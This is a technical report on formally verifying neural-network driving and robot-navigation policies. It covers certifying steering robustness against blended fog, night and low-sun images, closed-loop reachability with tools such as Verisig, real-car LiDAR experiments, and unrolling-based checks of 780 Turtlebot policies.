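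The idea has several forerunners. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) put extra layers in front of a network so that an ordinary verifier could work with a quantity such as brightness or contrast instead of separate pixels. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) represented different amounts of fog as points on the line from a clear image to a foggy one. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) blended photographs of speed-limit signs with a uniform haze colour and checked the result with Marabou. The choice of set mattered there, because on one image two classifiers tolerated the same amount of independent pixel change, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other (0.451 against 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1).

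Before settling on rendered images, Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula for fog, in which the scene fades with distance. It reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.848 (1 would be a perfect fit), yet the policy reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. A dataset of real photographs was also unsuitable because its clear and bad-weather views come from separate drives and so differ in viewpoint and scenery as well as weather. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that changes over time, which two fixed images can't represent.

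### How much steering error fits in the lane

The verifier can bound how far fog moves the steering, but a lane-keeping rule concerns the car's position. Ghalan and colleagues relate steering to position with the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels, front and rear, as a single wheel midway between them.

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car, with its mirrors, 2.164 metres. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres of room on each side. Suppose the steering is wrong by a constant small angle *e*, in radians. At speed *v*, with a distance *L* between the axles, the calculation has three steps:

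1. The car turns away from its proper heading at the rate *ve*/*L*, so after *t* seconds the heading is wrong by *vet*/*L*.
2. The sideways speed is *v* times the heading error, or *v*²*et*/*L*.
3. Over *T* seconds this adds up to a sideways drift of *v*²*T*²*e*/(2*L*).

Setting the drift to 0.668 metres, with *v* = 8.94, *L* = 3.005 and *T* = 1.85, gives *e* = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. The policy expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

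Most of these numbers are measurements of the car or the road, but *T*, the time a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane, is a fitted value. Ghalan and colleagues chose it to match the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway laps, then kept the same value for the arterial. The tolerance is sensitive to *T* because it depends on the square of *T*. Setting *T* to 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a surprised human driver needs to react, would make the tolerance about 50 per cent larger.

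### Why the test uses an average

At each camera position, or pose, the verifier bounds the difference in steering between the blended image and the clear one. The arterial has 133 poses, one for every eight decisions, or about every 14 metres. Ghalan and colleagues average the differences over the whole route and compare the average with 0.0120.

The first test used only the worst single frame. It rejected policies that drove cleanly, and it ranked two cases in the opposite order from their driving performance, which changing the threshold could not fix. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, or about nine decisions. But an error five times as large lasting only one decision turns the car by 2.5 degrees, and the next few commands can undo it.

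The property is that the average difference stays within 0.0120 in either direction, whatever the fog strength at each pose. The strength may differ from pose to pose, so the set includes fog that is thick at one point and absent 14 metres later. This makes the calculation easier because each strength affects only its own pose. The verifier can find the largest difference at each pose separately, then average them to get the largest possible average.

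Ghalan and colleagues compute the bounds with plain CROWN. To keep the bounds tight, they cut the range of *s* into 16 equal pieces, bound each one separately and keep the worst result. With only four pieces, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, too high for a certificate. The more elaborate alpha-CROWN took far longer and barely tightened the bounds.

Equal pieces are the simplest choice, but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, predict the best size for each new piece from the results on earlier ones. Within 90 minutes, their method verified on average 96 per cent of the largest range that could be certified, compared with 73 per cent for existing ways of splitting. It may also be possible to compute the largest deviation exactly. Along a single line of images, a ReLU network's output is a chain of straight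 segments, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that software can compute those segments quickly even for large networks. The largest deviation must then lie at the end of a segment.

One arterial case needs 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds, which take a few minutes to compute on a graphics processor, about as long as driving the case in simulation. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the bound covers vastly more than a simulated drive, because ten strengths at each of 133 poses would make 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive or sample. This number exaggerates the advantage. The poses contribute separately to the average, so running the policy on ten blends per pose, 1,330 images in all, is enough to find the worst of those combinations. The advantage of the proof is that it also covers the strengths between those ten.

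### The verdicts

Ghalan and colleagues compared each bound with three laps driven in the simulator with the condition at full strength. In the table, "certified" means the bound stayed within the tolerance, which corresponds to UNSAT. The distances are the car's largest offset from the middle of the lane, converted from feet, and the limit is 0.67 metres.

| Policy | Condition | Highway: drive | Highway: bound | Arterial: drive | Arterial: bound |
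|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | clear | 0.28 m | certified (vacuous) | 0.42 m | certified (vacuous) |
| Clear-trained | fog | 0.40 m | certified | left the lane | not certified |
| Clear-trained | night | left the lane | not certified | left the lane | not certified |
| Clear-trained | low sun | left the lane | not certified | left the lane | not certified |
| Mixed-trained | clear | 0.12 m | certified (vacuous) | 0.40 m | certified (vacuous) |
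| Mixed-trained | fog | 0.11 m | certified | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Mixed-trained | night | 0.26 m | certified | 0.30 m | not certified |
| Mixed-trained | low sun | 0.16 m | certified | 0.67 m | certified |

The four clear cases are uninformative because the method measures deviation from the clear image, which is zero in these cases. This leaves six informative comparisons on each road. On the highway, the method's results match the driving in all six, including the clear-trained policy's success in fog, which was absent from its training. But Ghalan and colleagues chose both the averaging test and the value of *T* on the highway, so some of this agreement comes from fitting the method to that road. The arterial is the fairer test, and the results match the driving in four of its six comparisons.

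The two disagreements concern the mixed-trained policy, which drives the arterial in fog and at night without leaving its lane. Ghalan and colleagues found specific strengths for each pose at which the average exceeds the tolerance, reaching 1.179 times the limit in fog and 1.210 times at night. These are counterexamples (SAT answers, in solver terms), so loose bounds did not cause the disagreements, and no sound verifier could have certified either case.

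These counterexamples, though, require fog that thickens and thins along the road in whatever pattern pushes the steering the same way at every pose. With one strength for the whole road, as in the driven laps, the average never leaves the tolerance. Some variation is reasonable, since real fog can be patchy and trees cast broken shadows, but the worst possible pattern is very unlikely. Because the set includes such patterns, a certificate over it is a stronger guarantee than one over uniform weather, but a failure to certify is less informative to an engineer.

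The certified low-sun case on the arterial has the opposite problem. In the drive, the car used its entire allowance of 0.668 metres. The tolerance is calculated as if the car were otherwise centred, leaving the whole allowance for the disturbance, but this policy already strays 0.40 metres in clear conditions. If only the remaining 0.27 metres were available, the tolerance would shrink from 0.0120 to about 0.0049. That may be too strict, since the two errors need not occur at the same place or in the same direction, but the present rule does not account for the clear-conditions error.

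### The failures at intermediate strengths

In the study, the clear-trained policy's average deviation on the arterial is 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so the policy would have passed in both if the bound had been computed only for the rendered conditions. But the deviation peaks at intermediate uniform strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at *s* = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at *s* = 0.60.

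A network with ReLUs can easily behave like this. In an invented example, the deviation is 0.035*s* − ReLU(0.05*s* − 0.02). The first term might come from a lane marking that fades, and the second from a unit that corrects the steering once the image looks clearly abnormal. The deviation is 0 in clear conditions and 0.005 in full fog, both well within 0.0120, but it reaches 0.014 at *s* = 0.4. Paterson and colleagues did not find this with haze on traffic signs. For all 30 images that they checked both ways, Marabou and a simple search by testing agreed on how much haze it took to cause a mistake.

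Ghalan and colleagues say that these peaks explain why the policy left its lane on every arterial lap in fog and low sun. The explanation doesn't fit, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the average deviation was within the tolerance, and never at *s* = 0.41 or *s* = 0.60. Driving at full strength revealed the fault, but the averaging test missed it when applied to the same images the condition produces. The verdict "not certified" was correct, but for a reason unrelated to the laps. The clear-trained policy in low sun on the highway seems to be a similar case. No uniform strength took its average outside the tolerance, so it was refused only because the strengths could vary freely, yet the car left its lane at full strength. The highway's perfect agreement thus depends partly on letting the strengths vary freely, which also produced the two disagreements on the arterial.

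So in at least three of the five cases in which a car left its lane, the average deviation under the driven condition looked acceptable. An average over a whole lap can easily miss a dangerous stretch. If the deviation were five times the tolerance at two neighbouring poses and zero at the other 131, the average would be less than a tenth of the tolerance. But an error of that size, held for the 1.6 seconds between the two poses and left uncorrected, moves the car about 2.5 metres sideways. A steady pull to the left on one half of the lap and an equal pull to the right on the other would average to zero.

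A second possible cause is that the verifier works from images taken at fixed poses, whereas a car that has drifted records different ones. The method is open-loop, and the link between a small average deviation and lane keeping is an empirical rule fitted on one road. A certificate therefore proves the statement about average steering, but not that the car stays in its lane, even in the simulator.

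### How far the intermediate failures can be trusted

Nobody has yet driven the intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work. The fog result is only 1.01 times the tolerance and would disappear if *T* were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. The low-sun result is sturdier and would still be about 1.23 times the tolerance at *T* = 1.5 seconds. At that value, the two counterexamples for the mixed-trained policy would drop to about 0.8 times the tolerance and no longer be violations. The arterial findings are evidently more sensitive to *T* than the highway verdicts, which Ghalan and colleagues report hold for any *T* within a range that includes 1.5 seconds and whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end.

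The intermediate images also may not look like intermediate weather. In the standard fog formula, contrast falls by a fixed proportion with every metre. Suppose full fog halves it every 20 metres, so that an object 80 metres away keeps 6 per cent of its contrast. In fog of half the density, that object would keep 25 per cent, but in a half-strength blend it keeps 53 per cent, because half of the clear image always shows through. At 20 metres the figures are much closer, at 71 and 75 per cent. The blend may therefore imitate thin fog fairly well on the road just ahead but poorly further away.

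Blends for night and low sun are harder to justify. In Ghalan and colleagues' low-sun condition, the terrain puts the whole road in shadow. A slightly higher sun would presumably light part of the road and leave a sharp shadow edge across it, whereas the blend shades the whole road evenly. At night, CARLA switches the car's headlights on, so a half-strength blend shows half-bright headlights in half-daylight. In low sun, the policy does worst at a blend strength of 0.60, which may not correspond to any time of day. Ghalan and colleagues rejected the fog formula because the policy steered differently with it than with rendered fog, and the blends could be tested the same way. CARLA can render thinner fog, so an engineer could compare the policy's steering on those images with its steering on the blends, then drive the laps.

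### Why the arterial is harder

The arterial is the harder road, although it is straight for 74 to 79 per cent of its length, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for the highway. Its bends are much tighter, with a smallest radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. By the bicycle model, a 22-metre bend needs about 8 degrees of steering and a 45-metre bend about 4.

Ghalan and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Larger networks were not the cause, because the fog bounds widened as the networks shrank. Rendering the arterial at the highway's resolution did not bring the results in fog within the tolerance either. They also trained sixteen more mixed-condition students, in two widths with eight random starting points each, and drove 83 laps, judged by a stricter standard than before. None of the students passed. Even the teacher strayed up to 0.51 metres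 in fog, 77 per cent of the available room.

From this they conclude that the road accounts for the difference. They treat the highway and the arterial as separate operational design domains, the term for the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The comparison can't show that the tight bends are responsible, because it covers only two roads, which also differ in scenery and lane markings and have separately trained policies. It does show that a tolerance and a type of network that work on one road may not work on the next, even when the task is only to keep the lane.

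### Proofs and statistical guarantees

*Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) gives probabilistic guarantees for camera-based driving under image changes too small for a person to notice. Such changes matter for deliberate attacks and sensor noise, but they don't include nightfall, which alters most of the image. The two studies cover different dangers, so a policy could pass either check and fail the other.

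They also offer different kinds of assurance. Unlike a bound from CROWN, a probabilistic guarantee allows for some failures and limits how common they are likely to be, for an assumed distribution of inputs. But statistical methods can often treat the policy as a black box, and they can apply to whole drives as easily as to single images. If an engineer drew 59 fog densities at random, rendered each one properly and drove a lap in it without a failure, she could say with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in fewer than 5 per cent of such draws. That is much weaker than a proof, but it would be about whether the car stays in its lane.

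## What changes when the car has to turn?

On a gentle road, a car can usually correct a brief steering error within a second or so, but a tight turn leaves much less room to do so. A model car with 0.45 metres between its axles and a maximum steering angle of 15 degrees in either direction follows a circle of radius 0.45/tan 15° = 1.68 metres at full lock, so a right-angled turn takes at least 2.6 metres. At 2.4 metres per second and ten decisions a second, the car covers that distance in eleven decisions, and starting the turn one decision late puts it 24 centimetres further into the corner. If the turn already required full lock, the car cannot steer any harder to make up the difference, and it may hit the outer wall even if every later command is the best one available.

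An open-loop property would have to specify the right command for every position in the corner, and even small permitted errors could add up to a crash. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every decision and still become unsafe over a long run. The verifier therefore has to analyze the policy and the car's motion together.

### From one set of states to the next

Closed-loop reachability does this by following a whole set of possible cars. For each decision, the verifier works through the same steps:

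1. It begins with a set of states, such as every position and heading the car might have.
2. A sensor model converts these states into all the readings the car could receive.
3. Bounds on the network give all the commands the policy could issue for those readings.
4. A motion model gives every state the car could pass through before the next decision.
5. If none of these states breaks the rule, the states at the end of the interval become the starting set for the next decision.

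The car's reachable set is the set of all states it can be in after a given time. The verifier can rarely compute this set exactly, so it uses a larger set with a simpler shape that contains it. If the larger set includes no forbidden state, the answer is UNSAT. If it includes one, the answer is unknown until someone finds a real drive that breaks the rule, because the car may not be able to reach that state.

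The extra states can accumulate quickly, even for the straight-lane car from the start of this report. Its policy steers by *s* = −2*y* − 0.6*θ*, and it starts between 0.3 and 0.6 metres left of the middle with a heading within 2 degrees of the lane, so its steering commands lie between −2.4 and 0.6 degrees. Each decision adds *s*/2.7 to the heading, so interval arithmetic gives a new heading between −2.89 and 2.22 degrees. The true range is −2 to 1.33 degrees. A heading of 2.22 degrees would require a car pointing 2 degrees left to steer 0.6 degrees left, but the policy only issues that command when the car points 2 degrees right.

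After five decisions, the computed offset reaches 0.855 metres, past the limit of 0.85, and the proof fails, although no real car in the set goes beyond 0.66. Keeping the command as a formula in *y* and *θ*, as CROWN does, gives the correct heading range after the first decision. But if the verifier then stores the result as a box, it no longer records which offsets go with which headings. The box still crosses the limit, though only after about 25 decisions, halfway through the five seconds, while the true set shrinks towards the middle of the lane.

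*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes the same problem in tools that use one kind of set for the network and another for the vehicle. Each conversion between the two kinds discards dependencies, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless.

### Verisig: a network written as motion

Tools for computing reachable sets existed long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Many work on hybrid systems, which have several modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping from one mode to another. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the network itself into a hybrid system, so that one of these tools can analyze it together with the vehicle.

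Their method applies to networks built from sigmoid units instead of ReLUs. A sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and its slope is σ(1 − σ). Verisig multiplies the input by an artificial time *t*, unrelated to the car's clock, and follows

*g*(*t*) = σ(*tx*)

from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. This quantity starts at 0.5, changes at the rate *xg*(1 − *g*) and ends at σ(*x*). For an input of 2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.88. For inputs anywhere between 1 and 2, a reachability tool can compute the set of end values, which runs from 0.73 to 0.88.

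All the units in one layer form a single mode. When *t* reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode, computes the weighted sums for the next layer, and resets *t* to 0 and the units to 0.5. After the last layer, it passes the command to the car. The same method works for tanh, a similar function that ranges from −1 to 1.

This conversion is exact. The approximation comes from Flow*, the reachability tool that Ivanov and colleagues used. No method can decide every reachability question about hybrid systems, so Verisig with Flow* is sound but not complete.

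One of their first tests was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to roll back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. They divided the starting positions into thirteen intervals and proved for twelve of them that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. They could not prove this for the last interval, and a simulation from its far end scored 88, so the policy does violate the requirement there.

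### What Taylor models add

Flow* stores a reachable set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. After one decision, the straight-lane car has the Taylor model

*y*₁ = *y*₀ + 0.01745*θ*₀ ± 0.000007
*θ*₁ = 0.7778*θ*₀ − 0.7407*y*₀

where *y*₀ and *θ*₀ are the starting offset and heading. The small interval covers the error from treating the sine of the heading as the heading itself. Because both formulas refer to the same starting values, the next decision can use them without creating impossible combinations. Terms cancel much as they do in CROWN, and the computed set stays close to the true one.

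In a turn, the sines and cosines in the motion model curve more, so the polynomials need higher powers. The error intervals also grow faster, because when the verifier multiplies two Taylor models, it multiplies each model's error by the whole range of the other's polynomial. Once the errors make up a large part of the set, the calculation is little better than interval arithmetic.

### A racing car in a hallway

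In *Case Study*, the same group (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested the limits of this approach on real turns. They used an F1/10 car, a small vehicle built for student-style racing, which steered itself along hallways. Every turn was a 90-degree right turn, so the track was effectively a square. The throttle was constant, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and ten times a second the policy chose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees.

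The policies' only input came from LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser rays. A full scan had 1,081 rays, but the policies used 21, 41 or 61. Ivanov and colleagues capped the range at 5 metres because their unit was unreliable beyond that.

The motion model was a bicycle model whose state consisted of the car's two coordinates, speed and heading. The sensor model calculated each ray's length from the distance to the wall and the angle at which the ray met it. This is much simpler than modelling a camera image, but the length of a ray nearly parallel to a wall is extremely sensitive to the car's heading. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, turning a ray from 80 to 81 degrees off the perpendicular lengthens it by almost half a metre. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, depending on the car's exact position, so the verifier has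 to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve policies with 21 rays and four with more, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh units. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3, which was designed to train more stably. Policies received 10 points for each decision without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. On straights they also lost 0.05 times the square of the steering angle, because smooth steering is easier to verify. At the maximum steering angle, this penalty would be 11.25 points, more than the 10-point reward. The researchers turned it off in corners so that training would not settle on a poor solution.

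### What Verisig could prove

The property required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or seventy decisions. That was long enough for the car to reach top speed, take one turn and get about halfway along the next hallway. The starting positions covered a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the first hallway.

Verisig could not handle the whole strip at once, so Ivanov and colleagues cut it into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and tried to verify each one separately. When that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. They gave up on a policy if Verisig had not finished the narrowest slices after ten hours.

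| Training | Units per layer | Rays | Policies proved | Slice width | Average time per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 or 0.5 cm | 1.1–1.6 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 4.5–4.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.3–2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 3.8–6.4 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for two slices | 0.2 cm | 3.3 hours |
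| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

Verifying one turn for the fastest TD3 policy required forty slices at 1.3 hours each, or about 53 hours of processor time. The slices could run in parallel on a machine with 80 cores.

Ivanov and colleagues put the limit at around 40 rays, less than 4 per cent of a full scan. That is slightly generous, because they stopped verifying two of the 100 slices for the 41-ray policy after 24 hours without a result. The policies without a proof may still be safe in the model.

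Verifying the network took between 5 and 20 per cent of the computing time, and modelling the car's motion and sensors took the rest. A faster network verifier would therefore have saved little time, unlike in the open-loop queries of the previous sections.

### Where the proof and the real car disagreed

Ivanov and colleagues next tested the twelve 21-ray policies in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Its shiny surfaces sometimes deflected the laser, and a deflected ray reads as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The team ran each policy ten times with most of those surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unaltered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker standard than staying 0.3 metres away.

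Grouping their results by how hard each policy was to verify gives this table:

| Verification result | Policies | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm slices | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm slices | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the policies with a proof were safe in 90 of 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting, and attribute the crashes to remaining LiDAR faults. But the two policies without a proof did at least as well, with 19 safe runs out of 20. The results therefore support the hallway model more than the use of proofs to tell good policies from bad ones.

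In the unmodified hallway, all ten proved policies crashed at least once, and one crashed in all ten runs. Policies that needed narrower slices did worse. Ivanov and colleagues see the narrow slices as a sign that a policy is sensitive to small changes in its input. That is plausible, but the training algorithm could explain the pattern equally well. TD3 policies were safe in 50 of 60 runs and DDPG policies in 22 of 60. The only DDPG policy proved with the wide slices crashed in eight of its ten runs.

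These crashes are consistent with the proofs, which assumed that every ray returns the exact distance to a wall. More than 90 per cent of the undeflected rays were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. But deflection can change a ray's reading from 1 metre to the 5-metre maximum, which is far outside the inputs the proofs covered.

To test this explanation, Ivanov and colleagues used the simulator to remove five random rays near the turn. Four policies then drove safely in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs. The same four had driven safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs in the unmodified hallway, so the simulated faults reproduced the pattern fairly well.

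The proofs would still have failed with a more realistic sensor model. If any five of the 21 rays can fail, there are 20,349 combinations at each decision, which would make verification much harder. More importantly, the simulated crashes show that the correct answer would be SAT for all four policies. The policies themselves needed to improve, but with the algorithms it used, the group could not train one that withstood the faults. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) later studied the same kind of car with random noise on each of 21 rays, which differs from a ray missing the wall altogether.

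### Closed-loop tools since 2020

The same group made the first improvements. A later version of Verisig replaced the artificial motion through each unit with a direct Taylor approximation. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, kept that approach and added two ways to control the error.

Verisig 2.0 uses preconditioning for sets that lie at an angle to the coordinate axes. An upright box around a square tilted by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, so the tool rotates the coordinates to fit the set before bounding it, which avoids much of this excess. When the error interval exceeds 1 per cent of the set's range, the tool uses shrink wrapping, which replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has almost no separate error. The tool can then track the whole set as a polynomial in later steps.

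On a 21-ray racing-car problem with 64 units per layer, Verisig 2.0 took 57 minutes, while its predecessor took 14.5 hours on the same machine. Nearly all of the gain came from the method, since using one processor core instead of 40 added only four minutes. This fifteenfold speedup may not apply to the 2020 proofs. Those took 1.1 to 2.4 hours per slice for networks of the same size, so the problem or the version of Verisig was probably different. *POLAR-Express* (2023), another tool based on Taylor models, reported faster verification and tighter reachable sets than six competitors.

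The annual ARCH-COMP event now compares closed-loop verifiers on shared problems. The 2026 event included four tools and twelve benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Two benchmarks resemble a turn. In one, a simple car model with a 500-unit policy must reach a small target within ten seconds. In the other, a robot must go around an obstacle directly between its starting area and its goal. The robot benchmark has two policies, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of inputs, which is meant to make it more robust. The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof.

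| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches target | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Robot, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |

CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Flow*'s Taylor models as formulas, so the analysis keeps the dependence on the starting state when it moves from the network to the car. It had to divide the robot's starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary policy but only 25 for the robust one. CORA verified the robust policy about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. How a policy is trained can evidently matter more than the choice of verifier.

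The fourth tool, immrax, treats the policy as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a single-pendulum benchmark, it found a violation of a property that the other three tools proved for the fixed-interval version. Both results can be correct because changing when the policy acts changes the system.

Policies that make frequent decisions remain hard to verify. A pole-balancing benchmark requires fifty decisions a second for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on it because of this frequency. CORA succeeded only after each side of the starting set was cut to 40 per cent of its original length, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the volume. They also found that the returning tools could solve almost the same benchmarks as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become considerably faster on several.

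These times look far better than those of 2020, but the problems are easier because the policies have simpler inputs. No policy in the 2026 benchmarks has more than twelve inputs, and the car and the robot receive their exact position, heading and speed. The racing car had to infer these from at least 21 distances, each of which could switch from measuring one wall to measuring another. The ARCH-COMP results therefore don't show whether current tools could handle more than 41 rays. The benchmark networks also have at most about a thousand units, while open-loop verifiers have handled networks with over a hundred million parameters. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still call single-decision verification the most mature kind, and their comparison table lists only one formal method that covers more than one decision.

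## How can a proof for one turn be extended to a whole route?

The racing-car proofs of 2020 covered seventy decisions, but CARLA's average navigation task takes about 2,770. Running the same reachability calculation for longer seldom works, because its overestimates accumulate. Splitting the starting set into narrower slices delays this, but the number of slices can grow exponentially. The pole-balancing results of 2026 suggest that long horizons are still a problem.

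An engineer can instead limit the proof to a small number of decisions, divide the route into segments and verify each type of segment once, or prove a property of a monitor that overrules the policy. Each option gives something up, and a theorem shows why no method can handle every case.

### Why there is no general method

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, studied a ReLU network that acts repeatedly on its environment. The environment's response is piecewise linear, like the network, and one action may have several possible results. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it eventually reaches a given set of states, even if the environment is deterministic and there is only one starting state.

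The proof makes the system imitate a computer program. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Akintunde and colleagues store the machine's current state, the symbol it is reading and the tape on either side in a few real numbers. For example, the symbols 2, 0 and 1 to the right of the current position could become 0.201. Multiplying by ten gives 2.01, so the next symbol is 2, and subtracting 2 leaves 0.01 for the rest of the tape. If the only symbols are 0, 1 and 2, the stored number never lies between 0.023 and 0.1 or between 0.123 and 0.2, and these gaps let a few ReLUs pick out the first digit.

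Each decision then carries out one step of the program, and the system reaches its "finished" state exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt.

For a car, the set of states could represent the destination or a collision. In a deterministic system, exactly one of "it eventually crashes" and "it never crashes" is true, so no algorithm can decide the second in general either, though a proof about a particular car may still exist. The construction also needs numbers with unlimited digits, which no real sensor or processor provides, so the theorem is more relevant to the limits of general-purpose verifiers than to cars.

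### Limiting the number of decisions

The question becomes decidable if it concerns a fixed number of steps, such as whether the system is safe after *k* decisions in every possible future. In a method called unrolling, the verifier can make *k* copies of the network, connect each copy's output to the next copy's input through a model of the environment, and treat the result as one large query. Akintunde and colleagues proved that checking safety for a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete, as is proving an ordinary property of a single ReLU network, but the query gets larger with every step.

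They tested this on a system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot could respond with any of three accelerations, so there were 3ᵏ possible histories after *k* seconds. A mixed-integer solver checked each history separately, with eight checks running in parallel. For one initial rate of descent, proving that the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically took 0.6 seconds for one step, 11 seconds for three and 797 seconds for six. Each extra step multiplied the time by about four, and at that rate ten steps would take almost three days.

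Violations were much quicker to find than proofs. With a steeper descent, the solver found a violation at each of steps two to five in less than four seconds, while the proof for step six took 569 seconds. Unrolling is therefore more useful for finding faults that appear early than for proving a whole route safe.

### Choosing among 780 robot policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used unrolling to choose between policies for a real Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot had to reach a target in an arena without a map. Each policy received seven laser distances, measured 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. It could move the robot forward 5 centimetres or turn it 30 degrees left or right. Each policy was a network with only 32 ReLUs, in two layers.

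Unrolling needs a rule that connects one reading to the next, and such a rule is hard to write without a map. Amir and colleagues solved this by making the robot's turns equal to the spacing of its lasers. After a right turn, six of the seven old distances reappear, each shifted by one place, and one is new. The verifier can therefore analyze a robot that turns on the spot without any other information about the arena.

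They checked six properties with Marabou:

- Three concerned collisions in a single decision. The robot must not move forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 centimetres straight ahead, ahead to the left or ahead to the right, if the other directions are clear.
- One concerned a right turn followed immediately by a left turn. The robot is then back where it started, with the same readings, and since the policy is deterministic it will repeat the two turns forever.
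- Two concerned a full circle of twelve left turns or twelve right turns, which would also repeat forever.

A SAT answer to a loop query thus proves, from only two or twelve decisions, that the robot can repeat that loop forever. An UNSAT answer rules out only the loop in the query, so the robot might still get stuck in another way, such as driving around a box repeatedly.

Amir and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. All 780 had reached the target in at least 96 per cent of attempts during training, so their success rates were little help in choosing between them. The table shows how many policies violated each property and, for the full circles, how many Marabou reached an answer for.

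| Property violated | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision ahead to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision ahead to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Right turn, then left turn | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. To choose between them, Amir and colleagues searched for the distance to an obstacle straight ahead below which each policy would never move forward. Each SAT or UNSAT answer halves the range of possible distances, so about seven queries narrow an 82-centimetre range to one centimetre. One policy would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 42 centimetres away. The other never moved forward with an obstacle closer than 88 centimetres,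 and it would probably take longer routes or fail to reach targets near obstacles.

The guarantee for the two policies that passed is weaker than it sounds. The robot takes whichever action has the highest score, but Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the forbidden action's score was highest by a set margin. They required this margin to compare the three algorithms fairly, since each produces scores on a different scale. For collisions, the margin was larger than the top action's lead in three quarters of the ordinary decisions they sampled. An UNSAT answer therefore does not rule out the robot driving into an obstacle when the scores are close, and the table may understate the number of faulty policies.

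Amir and colleagues also searched for collisions with a gradient-based attack, which found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that Marabou found. The attack started from only one point per query, so a more thorough search might have found more. On the physical robot, they confirmed that policies with SAT answers behaved badly. They don't report the number of trials, so the tests support the counterexamples but don't show how often these policies would fail in normal use.

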